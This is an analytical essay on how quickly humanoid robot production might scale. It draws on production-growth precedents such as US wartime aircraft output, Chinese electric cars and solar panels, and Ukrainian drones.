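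There is some evidence that robots can do useful factory work, though so far it comes from a short trial described by the robots' maker, AgiBot. In June, eight of its robots worked around the clock for six days on a tablet production line in Nanchang, loading, unloading and moving parts. AgiBot says they placed parts to within a millimeter and sorted good products from bad without a mistake. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took a week or two. If other factories have the same experience, demand could grow quickly once a few difficult installations are working.

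Current growth is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if robots could replace workers. Demand for capable robots would be far larger, which could speed up production. But those robots might also need better hands and longer working lives, and some of today's output is small, fairly simple machines for research and entertainment. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1 are the main products in that market. A company that has made thousands of these has learned a lot about mass-producing motors and joints, but it may need a different design and different suppliers to make a robot that can do a machinist's job.

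### What counts as a robot

In 2025, the world made about a thousand drones and two thousand wheeled robots for every humanoid. The table compares the output of each kind of robot with the 12 million a year in *AI 2027*. For factory and warehouse humanoids, it gives an annual rate, calculated by doubling the estimate of 4,000 for the first half of 2026.

| Starting point | Robots a year | Increase needed to reach 12 million a year | Doublings needed |
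|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids for factories and warehouses, 2026 | 8,000 | 1,500x | 10.6 |
| All humanoids, 2025 | 16,000 | 750x | 9.6 |
| All humanoids, 2026 (Counterpoint forecast) | 50,000 | 240x | 7.9 |
| Humanoids made in China, 2026 (ministry forecast) | 100,000 | 120x | 6.9 |
| Industrial robots, 2025 | 600,000 | 20x | 4.3 |
| Drones, 2025 | 16 million | Already passed | – |
| Wheeled robots, 2025 | 33 million | Already passed | – |

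The choice between humanoids and drones as a starting point matters much more than the dispute over how many humanoids companies shipped in 2026. The highest count is about twice the lowest, a difference of one doubling, or about six months of growth at the 2022–2025 pace. Starting from drones instead of humanoids makes a difference of ten doublings, or five years at the same pace.

The robots that matter for an industrial explosion are those that can help make more robots. Robot vacuum cleaners can't, although their makers could supply some of the motors, batteries and sensors. Industrial arms already do, but mostly in fixed positions and on tasks engineers have set up in advance. Humanoids might eventually do the remaining factory jobs, but fewer of them have been made than of the other two types.

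## How fast did wartime industry expand in the 1940s?

American aircraft production in the Second World War is one of the best-documented cases of a country trying to make as many complicated machines as it could, with cost a secondary concern. The United States built about 1,800 military planes in 1938, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Expands*. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 a year. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of the wartime aircraft plants. American factories made more than 96,000 planes in 1944.

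### Growth in aircraft output

The production figures below come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. An airframe is a plane's body, wings and tail. Total airframe weight is a better measure of output than the number of planes, because a four-engine bomber takes far more work to build than a small trainer. The multipliers for 1945 compare output in the first eight months, scaled up to a full year, with output in 1944.

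| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Doubling time (months) | Airframe weight, with spares (million lb) | Annual multiplier | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8 | 8 | 24.6 | – | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 7 | 90.5 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 9 | 314.8 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 14 | 758.8 | 2.4 | 9 |
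| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 73 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 1945 (January–August) | 46,001 | 0.7 | – | 580.3 | 0.8 | – |

The growth rate peaked in 1941 on both measures. The largest increase in the number of planes came in 1943, when factories made 38,000 more than in 1942, but they were starting from a much larger base by then, so the year-over-year multiplier had fallen to 1.8.

The total weight of aircraft produced grew faster than the number of aircraft because the planes got bigger. Trainers fell from nearly half of the planes made in 1941 to 8% in 1944, and the average weight roughly tripled. Heavy bomber production grew fastest, from 313 in 1941 to 2,576 in 1942, but an eightfold rise is easier to achieve from such a small base.

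Monthly output peaked in March 1944 and the military then cut its orders, so the low multiplier for that year doesn't mean that factories had reached a physical limit. Growth had already been slowing, however. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces tables whose totals differ from the history's by about 1%, shows December output at 2.9 times its year-earlier level in 1941, 2.2 times in 1942 and 1.6 times in 1943. Deliveries were usually behind schedule in these years, so the government would have taken more planes if they had been available. Monthly output rose from 255 planes in January 1940 to 9,086 in March 1944, doubling about every 10 months.

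No other major producer with yearly figures in *The Production Record* doubled its aircraft output in a single year. The largest increases were 1.9-fold in Britain in 1940 and in Japan in 1943, and 1.6-fold in Germany in 1943. Germany had started from a much higher level, with almost four times America's output in 1939. Its aircraft count also overstates its later growth, because it switched to smaller planes. In 1944 it made 56% more aircraft than the year before, but their total airframe weight rose only 23%.

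### Fighters, tanks and synthetic rubber

According to Denain and Rivière, American fighter output multiplied by 2.8 each year during the war, compared with 1.25 before it. Official delivery figures give a lower average of 2.2 for 1940 to 1944. Factories delivered 1,689 fighters in 1940, 4,421 in 1941, 10,780 in 1942, 24,005 in 1943 and 38,895 in 1944, so the yearly multipliers were 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6.

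Denain and Rivière may have included the jump from 1939 to 1940, when output of all military aircraft rose 2.8-fold, or stopped their average before 1944. Fighter output rose 23-fold in four years, which is about 2.2-fold a year. At 2.8-fold a year, it would have risen 61-fold. With an annual multiplier of 2.2 rather than 2.8, the war raised the multiplier by a factor of about 1.75 rather than 2.2. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2.2 that Denain and Rivière apply to robots, but not at the top of it.

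Their other wartime cases are also averages, and they vary widely. The table adds doubling times to their multipliers.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier during the war | Doubling time before | Doubling time during the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months |
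| US synthetic rubber | About 1.0 | 4.65 | None | 5 months |

American tank output grew much faster than Soviet output, probably because the Soviet Union already made tanks in large numbers before the war and the United States made very few. Both countries badly wanted tanks, which suggests that a government's determination alone is not enough to match the American growth rate.

Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it is the least useful guide to robots. The industry started from almost nothing, and Denain and Rivière note that it took four years to build even with huge government investment. At 4.65 times a year, output would have risen about 470-fold in that time. Rubber is also made in chemical plants, which don't have to assemble thousands of precisely made parts. Its growth rate is well outside the range that Denain and Rivière use for robots, and leaving it out seems right.

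### The head start

Aircraft production grew fastest in 1941, the year before America was fully at war, largely because Britain and France had already paid for part of the expansion. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, their orders may have brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. By the late summer of 1940, Britain planned to buy more than 14,000 American planes. By February 1941, the two countries had committed $123 million to enlarging plants and speeding up production, and their orders had roughly quadrupled America's capacity to make aircraft engines. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million at the start of 1941.

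The American government found it harder to get manufacturers to expand. In June 1940, Congress cut the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and the companies refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Manufacturers were also afraid that a short emergency would leave them with expensive factories and no customers. In October, Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants against tax over five years, instead of the 16 to 20 years the companies said it would otherwise take.

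Even in wartime, private investors would not take on most of the risk. The government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Usually the Defense Plant Corporation, a public body, built the factories and leased them to manufacturers.

These new factories contributed little when growth was fastest. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none, including Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, reached full production before 1943. Older plants, many of them with new extensions, accounted for most of the expansion in 1941 and 1942. They also ran longer hours. Ilzetzki calculates that by the end of 1942 the median airframe plant was running at 52% of its round-the-clock capacity, compared with about 35% in peacetime.

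By the end of 1943, the country had more aircraft factories than it needed. Planners had underestimated how much each square foot of floor could produce, and getting new plants into full production was harder than building them.

The Depression had also left many workers and machines idle. According to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, war production rose from 2% of total output in 1939 to 10% in 1941 and 40% in 1943, and nearly all of it came from growth in total output and cuts in civilian investment, so consumption did not have to fall.

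But idle labor can explain only the first part of the expansion. By late 1941 the economy was close to full employment, and aircraft output by weight then grew another twelvefold by 1944. Manufacturers had to draw workers from other industries and from outside the workforce. Aircraft employment rose from 100,000 at the start of 1940 to a peak of about 2.1 million in late 1943 (Levenson 1944, *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*). Women held about 5% of the jobs in the main airframe plants in January 1942 and 40% in August 1944.

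### Freezing the designs

Before the war, aircraft companies worked more like craft workshops than car factories. An order for 50 planes was large. Skilled mechanics assembled each plane, adjusting the parts to fit. Mass production needed parts that fitted without adjustment, and manufacturers asked the military to stop changing its designs for long enough to make tooling worthwhile. Carmakers, by contrast, could count on building the same model for at least a year.

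The military agreed in principle but could not keep to it, because crews in different climates and battles needed different guns, radios, armor and fuel tanks. As a compromise, factories mass-produced a standard model, and modification centers altered it afterward. The first center opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and there were eventually 28, though never all at once. At their peak they employed more than 45,000 people. A plane might need from a dozen to many hundreds of hours of extra work before it was ready for combat.

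The official output figures therefore include many planes that were not yet fit for use. For a heavy bomber, the missing work was fairly small, at a few hundred hours, or a few percent of the labor needed to build one. A shortage of spare parts was more serious. Under pressure to deliver complete planes, the Air Corps and the manufacturers had neglected spares, and in the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. As late as August 1943, it ordered factories to build up to 200 fewer B-24 bombers so that they could catch up on spares.

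Most of the growth also came from planes designed well before the war reached America. *The Production Record* gives dates for twelve major combat planes, and design work on all of them had begun by January 1941. Designs begun before 1939 took an average of four and a quarter years to reach the 500th plane, excluding the B-17, which peacetime budgets had held back. Later designs took about three years, and the fastest, the P-51 fighter, took two. A ramp-up that had to start with designing the product would have looked much slower in its first few years.

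### What ran short

Machine tools (the lathes, mills and presses that cut and shape metal) ran short first. From 1940 to 1942, nearly every major aircraft manufacturer blamed delays on the shortage at some point, and engine makers complained most. The Martin company's bomber plant in Omaha should have had all its tools by January 1942 but had only half. Small suppliers were short of tools too, so a complete airframe might be held up because a workshop lacked the lathe to make one part.

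The machine-tool industry was small and specialized, and could not expand quickly. Aircraft companies did better than most because they ordered early. In 1940, for the first time, they bought more machine tools than the car industry. The Air Corps wanted to stop exports of useful tools, but Britain and later the Soviet Union also needed them. In 1942 alone, the United States sent Britain 47,000. After Pearl Harbor, the government set up a pool of common tools that it could assign to whichever factory needed them. By the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed, and by the middle of 1943 the country had a substantial surplus.

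Aluminum was already scarce in 1941, and as machine tools became easier to get, it became the input that limited production at many plants. When the expansion began, the Aluminum Company of America was the only US producer, and the Air Corps relied on its estimates of future need, which were much too low. Planes also needed aluminum in particular forms, such as forgings and high-strength sheet, so a factory with plenty of one could still stop for lack of another. In March 1942, Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, reported that Ford could double its daily output of large aircraft engines if it had enough aluminum. He had also protested that the Navy was using the metal in soda fountains and lockers.

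The government paid for new aluminum plants and bought more aluminum from Canada. Engineers tried building planes from steel and wood instead, with disappointing results. Better ways of shaping the metal helped, as did a new system for allocating it, the Controlled Materials Plan. Under the plan, fourteen government agencies, including the War and Navy Departments, each received a fixed allotment of steel, copper and aluminum every quarter (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). The agencies had to fit their production programs to the metal available, which made it harder for factories to hoard.

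After the summer of 1943, aluminum limited aircraft output only in isolated cases, and by the end of the year the government had cancelled three new plants. But the Controlled Materials Plan deserves little credit for the speed of the expansion, because it came into partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July, after the two years of fastest growth. It probably did more to keep the industry running smoothly once it was already very large.

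Officials disagreed about why aircraft production was lagging. In March 1943, Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, blamed mainly poor management, while the Air Forces blamed material shortages. Both explanations have some support. Factories ran out of particular aluminum parts, but the five leading airframe companies had also grown from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943, and experienced managers and engineers were scarce throughout.

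From the second half of 1943, the last major worry was skilled labor. The industry never had serious trouble finding enough people, because assembly lines had split the work into tasks that newcomers could learn. But the newcomers needed skilled supervisors, whom the military kept drafting. The Air Forces got many key technicians deferred and at least once sent serving soldiers back to a factory. Turnover added to the problem, since manufacturers in 1942 had to hire 2,100 people to increase their workforce by 1,000.

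### How much did the factories learn?

Airframe output by weight rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944. *The Production Record* estimates that the workforce grew perhaps 16-fold and floor space perhaps 12-fold, and concludes that new production techniques mattered more than anything else. These figures don't quite support that conclusion. If the workforce grew 16-fold, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold, so extra workers account for more of the increase than higher productivity does. However, new techniques made it possible to use so many untrained workers, so the effects of technique and workforce growth are hard to separate.

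The engineer Theodore Wright had already found an experience curve in aircraft production in 1936. As Ahern and Ritschel (2025) explain, his curve tracks the average cost of all the planes built so far. If the first plane costs C₁, the average cost of the first N planes is

C(N) = C₁ × N^(−b)

The exponent b determines how fast the labor needed per plane falls as output grows. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* tests a version known as the "Minus One-third Curve" or the "Eighty Per Cent Curve". The two names describe nearly the same curve, because when b is one-third, each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the average labor per plane by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. On this curve, the first 1,000 planes take an average of about a tenth as much labor each as the first plane.

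Official figures in *The Production Record* show the hours of labor, including subcontractors' work, needed to build seven types of plane at particular plants in January 1943 and January 1944. As a rough check, the next table compares the actual fall in hours with the fall that an 80% curve predicts from the number of planes each plant had built since 1940.

| Plane and plant | Built by end of 1942 | Built by end of 1943 | Predicted fall in hours | Actual fall in hours |
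|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber, Boeing, Seattle | 1,456 | 3,796 | 27% | 47% |
| B-24 bomber, Consolidated Vultee, San Diego | 1,299 | 3,644 | 28% | 42% |
| B-25 bomber, North American, Inglewood | 1,290 | 2,543 | 20% | 28% |
| P-38 fighter, Lockheed, Burbank | 1,471 | 3,684 | 26% | 35% |
| P-47 fighter, Republic, Farmingdale | 517 | 3,543 | 46% | 59% |
| C-46 transport, Curtiss, Buffalo | 46 | 399 | 50% | 56% |
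| C-54 transport, Douglas, Santa Monica | 26 | 89 | 33% | 56% |

Hours fell faster than the curve predicts in all seven cases. These plants may have learned faster than usual, but some of the improvement may have had little to do with how many planes a plant had built. Better machine tools and a steadier supply of aluminum would have helped new and experienced plants alike.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* This is almost impossible in most industries because production grows steadily, so experience rises in step with time. Falling prices also bring in more customers, which adds to experience and makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Wartime data help with both problems because military needs largely determined demand, and production of many items rose quickly and then dropped. Ford's output of one armored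 car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943, four months after production began, and then fell sharply, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling.

Lafond and his co-authors collected 152 monthly series on labor productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data on more than 500 military products. They found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs, though products varied widely. A surge in production can therefore lower costs, but by less than a simple experience curve would predict, because some of the decline would have happened anyway.

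Liberty ships, the standardized cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers, were for decades a favorite example of learning through practice. In a 1965 study, Leonard Rapping attributed most of the large drop in labor per ship to experience. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found records in the National Archives of the yards' investment in equipment and of how well the ships had held up. Including the new investment data considerably changed the estimated rate of learning. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary of Thompson's result, labor productivity had risen mostly because workers had more equipment. Thompson also found that yards had achieved some of the gains by building worse ships.

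Ilzetzki raises a different objection to learning curves. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to deliver, so the best plants gained the most experience. Experience then appears to cause high productivity even if those plants were better to begin with. In the aircraft records, the production lines that gained more experience were already more productive the year before.

To get around this, he used changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, every bomber plant tended to get more orders, whether or not it was efficient. He therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. His data cover 204 production lines in 61 plants and include the labor hours that went into the last plane each line delivered each month.

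Ilzetzki found that a 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of 1% within a year. If that held for large increases, doubling a plant's orders would raise its productivity by about 26%, so the plant would still need roughly 60% more labor and floor space to fill them. The one-third figure happens to match the exponent in the traditional airframe curve, but it measures the response to current demand instead of accumulated experience. Demand and experience moved together so closely during the war that he could not cleanly separate their effects.

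After a rise in demand, productivity growth was 60% to 100% higher in plants that were already making heavy use of their labor or equipment at the start of the war than in plants with more slack. The busier plants shifted about 10% of their production hours to subcontractors within six months, worked harder to keep absenteeism down, and were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods. As productivity improved in 1943, the median plant was able to cut back its shifts, and the average working week fell from nearly 50 hours to about 45.

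## How fast have electric cars, solar panels and drones expanded since 2010?

Chinese factories made about 8,000 electric vehicles in 2011 and 16.6 million in 2025. This growth happened in peacetime, while buyers could still choose petrol cars. Over roughly the same period, China also raised its solar panel output about fiftyfold, and Ukraine built a drone industry during a war. Electric cars and drones are more like robots than wartime aircraft were, because they contain the same kinds of motors, batteries and electronics.

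### Electric cars

Chinese statistics group battery-electric vehicles, plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell vehicles, including buses and trucks, as "new energy vehicles". The table gives yearly production figures from the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers. The 2015 figure appears in Nash's *Chinese start-ups ‘leapfrog’ foreign competitors in EV segment*, and the 2025 figure in Xinhua's *China's auto output, sales reach new highs in 2025* (2026).

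| Year | New energy vehicles made in China | Annual multiplier | Doubling time of output (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8,400 | – | – |
| 2012 | 12,600 | 1.5 | 21 |
| 2013 | 17,500 | 1.4 | 25 |
| 2014 | 78,500 | 4.5 (fastest year) | 6 |
| 2015 | 340,000 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 2016 | 517,000 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 2017 | 794,000 | 1.5 | 19 |
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 1.6 | 18 |
| 2019 | 1.24 million | 0.98 | – |
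| 2020 | 1.37 million | 1.1 | 87 |
| 2021 | 3.55 million | 2.6 | 9 |
| 2022 | 7.06 million | 2.0 | 12 |
| 2023 | 9.59 million | 1.4 | 27 |
| 2024 | 12.9 million | 1.3 | 28 |
| 2025 | 16.6 million | 1.3 | 33 |

Other counts differ slightly. China's industry ministry put 2015 output at 379,000 vehicles, according to CCPIT's *Policies help NEV 2015 output to quadruple to 379,000 units* (2016). The International Energy Agency's yearly review, *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), counts 16 million electric cars for China in 2025, out of nearly 22 million worldwide.

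The fastest three years were 2013 to 2016, when output grew 29-fold, or 3.1-fold a year. But output in 2013 was lower than the number of vehicles that BYD, China's largest electric carmaker, sold every two days in 2025. Some of the reported vehicles may also never have been built, since in 2016 the government penalized several carmakers that had defrauded its subsidy program of almost 10 billion yuan.

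The years from 2020 to 2023 are better evidence about large-scale production. Output had stalled in 2019, when the government cut subsidies sharply. It then rose sevenfold in three years, from 1.4 million to 9.6 million, as manufacturers, including Tesla at its new Shanghai factory, offered cars that more people wanted. On average, output grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, doubling every 13 months.

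BYD grew faster than the industry. It sold about 190,000 new energy vehicles in 2020, 600,000 in 2021, 1.86 million in 2022 and 3.02 million in 2023. Sales grew 16-fold in three years, slightly more than the 14-fold rise in American military aircraft output from 1940 to 1943. A single company can grow this fast partly by taking customers, suppliers and workers from its rivals, which a whole industry can't do. BYD also made its own batteries, and in March 2022 it stopped making cars that run only on petrol, which freed factory space and staff. Its growth slowed to 41% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, when it sold 4.6 million.

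Much of the national ramp-up was also a switch from one kind of car to another. Xinhua reports that China's total vehicle output rose 10.4% in 2025, to 34.5 million. That is an increase of about 3.3 million, while output of new energy vehicles rose by 3.7 million, so output of other vehicles fell by nearly half a million. An electric car needs a new drivetrain and a large battery, but its seats, windows, tires, body panels and paint can come from the car industry's existing suppliers and workshops. Humanoid makers have no older humanoid industry to take over, though they might take over part of the car industry.

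### Solar modules

Manufacturers measure solar panel production in gigawatts, the power the panels would produce in full sun. A common panel in 2023 produced 550 watts, so 1 gigawatt is about 1.8 million panels. Panels have become more powerful, so their number has grown more slowly than their total capacity.

Most of the figures below come from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association. IEA PVPS (2016), a survey by the International Energy Agency's solar research program, reports the association's count for 2015. IEA PVPS (2025) reports the count for 2023, and TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* reports the count for 2025.

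| Year | Modules made in China (GW) | Annual multiplier | Doubling time of output (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | – | – |
| 2011 | 21 | 1.9 (fastest year) | 13 |
| 2012 | 23 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 2013 | 27 | 1.2 | 48 |
| 2014 | 36 | 1.3 | 32 |
| 2015 | 44 | 1.2 | 40 |
| 2017 | 75 | 1.3 (average of two years) | 31 |
| 2018 | 86 | 1.1 | 63 |
| 2019 | 99 | 1.1 | 61 |
| 2020 | 125 | 1.3 | 36 |
| 2021 | 182 | 1.5 | 22 |
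| 2022 | 295 | 1.6 | 17 |
| 2023 | 518 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 2024 | 627 | 1.2 | 44 |
| 2025 | 575 | 0.9 | – |

Growth in solar panel output sped up for four years in a row after 2019, although growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger. Output rose about fourfold from 2020 to 2023, the fastest three-year stretch. In 2023 it grew by almost as large a factor as in 2011, from a base about 27 times as large. The size of the 2025 drop is uncertain. GreentechLead's *China Solar PV Market Hits Record 317 GW in 2025* reports SolarPower Europe's figure of about 620 GW for that year, which would make the drop 1% instead of 8%.

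### How China expanded so quickly

The Chinese government was paying for electric cars long before factories made many of them. According to *Why China Succeeds* (2026), a government plan called for enough capacity by the end of 2011 to build 500,000 new energy vehicles a year. The plan included 10 billion yuan of funding and low-interest loans for manufacturers, and in 2010 the government began to subsidize private buyers. Factories made 8,400 vehicles in 2011, less than 2% of the target capacity.

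China's electric vehicle output grew rapidly only after a new round of subsidies in late 2013, worth up to $9,800 for a car and $81,600 for a bus. From 2009 to 2022, China spent about 200 billion yuan on subsidies and tax breaks for electric vehicles. Its factories made about 16 million of them in those years, so the average support was around 12,000 yuan ($1,700) per vehicle, though early buyers received far more.

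Local governments competed for factories by offering cheap land, loans and sometimes direct investment. In 2020, for example, the city of Hefei led a 7 billion yuan investment in Nio, a carmaker running short of cash, and Nio agreed to put its Chinese headquarters there.

Carmakers could also find most of their parts nearby, in what the IEA describes as a tightly clustered supply chain running from mineral refining to finished cars. China makes over 80% of the world's battery cells, about 85% of cathode active material and more than 90% of anode active material. In 2021, the fastest recent year, production of new energy vehicles rose 2.6-fold, and CATL, the largest battery maker, increased its output 2.7-fold. HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute's *Global Supply Chain Report* (2025) credits China's lead in solar panels to a similar mix of large scale, companies that handle several production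 stages themselves, and government support.

Solar manufacturers could expand by duplicating production lines. Equipment makers sell much the same lines to every customer, so a company that wants to double its output can buy a second set of machines and run them the same way. Standard products make this easier. IEA PVPS reports that two wafer sizes had 98% of the market in 2023, and that nine leading companies agreed on a common module size that July. Humanoid robots are not yet standardized, and their designs still change often, as aircraft designs did before the military agreed to freeze them.

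Finally, Chinese companies build more factories than they need, which lets output rise without waiting for construction. IEA PVPS's figures show that China's module plants ran at about 65% of capacity in 2015 and 56% in 2023, and figures in TaiyangNews imply 53% for 2025. At the end of 2022, China could already make about 550 GW of modules a year. It made 518 GW in 2023, so the industry's fastest recent year of growth needed hardly any new module factories.

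The losses came later, as the number of electric carmakers in China fell from about 500 in 2019 to about 100 in 2023. The IEA describes a price war that squeezed profits and pushed companies to export, and Chinese factories made 20% more electric cars in 2025 than were sold in China. According to the IEA, total car sales in China fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, but a 65% rise in exports limited the fall in production to about 6%. Investors who built only where they expected a normal return would have built fewer factories, and the ramp-up would have been slower.

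### The polysilicon shortage

Most solar panels are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Manufacturers melt it, grow it into crystals and slice the crystals into wafers, which they turn into cells and then modules. Polysilicon was in short supply in 2021.

| Year | Polysilicon made in China (tonnes) | Annual multiplier | Multiplier for modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 396,000 | – | – |
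| 2021 | 505,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | 857,000 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 1.47 million | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 1.34 million | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The polysilicon shortage began because the later stages of production expanded first. TaiyangNews' *China Produced 27.5% More Polysilicon In 2021* gives 2021 growth as 41% for wafers and 46% for modules. A module line can be running in less than a year, but a polysilicon plant is a large chemical works that typically takes at least a year and a half to build and bring to full output.

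China's polysilicon imports rose 13% in 2021, to 114,000 tonnes, and those from Japan more than tripled, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon imports into China climbed to 114,000 tons in 2021*. The increase from Japan was probably due to the Japanese company Sharp selling off old stocks. The extra imports were far too small to close the gap between supply and demand, and the price rose from about 80 yuan a kilogram at the start of 2021 to about 300 in the second half of 2022.

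These prices attracted newcomers. PV Tech's *China expected to add up to 99GW of solar PV every year* reported that three of them, Baofeng Energy, Qinghai Lihao and Jiangsu Runyang, were planning a combined 900,000 tonnes of yearly capacity. All of China had made 505,000 tonnes in 2021.

Polysilicon output grew by 70% in 2022, faster than module output, but the price kept climbing for most of the year, partly because companies had built too many wafer plants. IEA PVPS's figures imply that wafer makers could make about 650 GW a year by the end of 2022 but produced only about 370 GW that year. With so many idle machines, they would bid for any polysilicon that came onto the market.

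The price of polysilicon collapsed around the end of 2022, roughly two years after it began to climb, as the new plants started production. Companies still finished the many other plants they had started while the price was high. Chinese capacity reached 2.3 million tonnes in 2023 and 2.85 million in 2024, according to CEIC's *China Photovoltaic*, while output in 2024 was 1.82 million tonnes, according to SMM's *2024 Operational Performance of the National PV Manufacturing Industry*. When a futures exchange listed polysilicon in December 2024, Fastmarkets reported a benchmark price of 38.6 yuan a kilogram, about an eighth of the peak.

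Output then fell 26% in 2025, its first yearly fall since 2013, according to PVTIME's *PVBL Report*. PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* reports that two of the largest producers discussed a $7 billion fund to buy and shut down a third of the country's polysilicon capacity.

Polysilicon supply therefore took about two years to catch up with demand, even though China builds chemical plants quickly and prices had risen to nearly four times their starting level. Lithium for car batteries went through a similar cycle in the same years. Both shortages slowed growth, but neither stopped it. Module output still grew 46% in 2021 and 62% in 2022 because the supply of polysilicon, the limiting input, was also growing fast. Nobody can tell how many more modules China would have made with unlimited polysilicon.

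### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine roughly doubled its drone output each year without large factories. The figures for 2023 to 2025 and the plan for 2026 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026).

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 2.8 (fastest year) |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | 1.8 |
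| 2026 (plan) | 7 million | 1.8 |

Many of these are FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Volunteers paid for many of the early ones and assembled them in home workshops, according to *Game of drones* (2025) by the Polish research institute OSW. In Ukraine's aircraft industry, which now consists mostly of drone makers, 41 companies registered in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. In 2024 the government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones at an average of about 71,000 hryvnias ($1,700) each.

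Small workshops were hard for Russia to bomb and could adapt drones for particular units. But they left Ukraine's drone forces with a confusing mix of more than 250 models of uneven quality. When the government introduced certification in December 2024 to deal with this, purchases slowed.

The number of drones overstates the industry's growth. OSW reports that the value of its sold output rose from 23.6 billion hryvnias in 2023 to 42.9 billion in 2024, a factor of 1.8, while the number of drones rose by a factor of 2.8. Ukraine was apparently making a larger share of small, cheap drones, or making the same ones for less. Drones also don't accumulate as robots would, because the army loses them about as fast as it gets them. Output can therefore double every year with little change in the stock.

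Ukraine could expand drone production so quickly because it mostly does final assembly. Its manufacturers rely on China for motors, batteries, cameras, radio equipment and electronics, which Chinese factories were already making in enormous numbers for other products. About 90% of the fiber available for drones guided by fiber-optic cable, which can't be jammed, is also Chinese. OSW thinks a complete Chinese embargo is unlikely, partly because most of the goods arrive through other countries.

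Stated capacity is well above output here too. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the industry's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, but the defense minister said the armed forces would receive 3 million in 2025, according to ArmyInform, a military news site. The 10 million in TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* is also a capacity, despite the headline.

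### Why the global drone multiplier is so low

Denain and Rivière's multiplier for drones looks very small compared with these figures. They estimate that the war in Ukraine raised it from 1.11 to 1.32 a year, and they label the row "World FPV drone production". That label is hard to reconcile with their own account of FPV production growing from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. The 1.32 multiplier is close to the 1.29 they find for all drones worldwide, including toys and camera drones, so the row probably measures that much larger market.

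A rough calculation supports this reading. At a multiplier of 1.29, the estimated 16 million drones made worldwide in 2025 imply about 12.4 million in 2024. Ukraine made 2.2 million of those, and the rest of the world made 10.2 million. If output outside Ukraine had grown at the pre-war multiplier of 1.11, it would have reached 11.3 million in 2025. Adding Ukraine's 4 million gives 15.3 million, or 1.24 times the 2024 total. That accounts for most of the increase from 1.11 to 1.32, without counting any wartime growth in Russia.

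Ukraine's drone industry grew about 80% in 2025 while the world's grew about 30%, and both figures can be right. The global figure is a reasonable guide to how a demand shock affects a product that factories already make by the million, such as robot vacuum cleaners, but it is a poor guide to humanoids, whose output is still small. Dividing 1.32 by 1.11 gives an acceleration of only 1.2, which is below the range of 1.4 to 2.2 that Denain and Rivière apply to robots, so they don't seem to have relied on the global figure.

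### Artillery shells

The same war created an urgent demand for artillery shells, which Ukraine's allies struggled to meet. Before the invasion in February 2022, American plants made about 14,000 standard 155-millimeter shells a month (roughly 170,000 a year). They made about 28,000 a month (roughly 340,000 a year) in late 2023 and about 40,000 a month (roughly 480,000 a year) in early 2025. The US Army had hoped to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025.

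European Union officials put the bloc's capacity at about 300,000 shells a year before the war and 1 million in January 2024, and expected 2 million by the end of 2025. Actual output was probably lower than these stated capacities. Denain and Rivière estimate that combined American and European output was flat before the war and then grew 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months. The American figures alone give growth of only about 1.4-fold a year.

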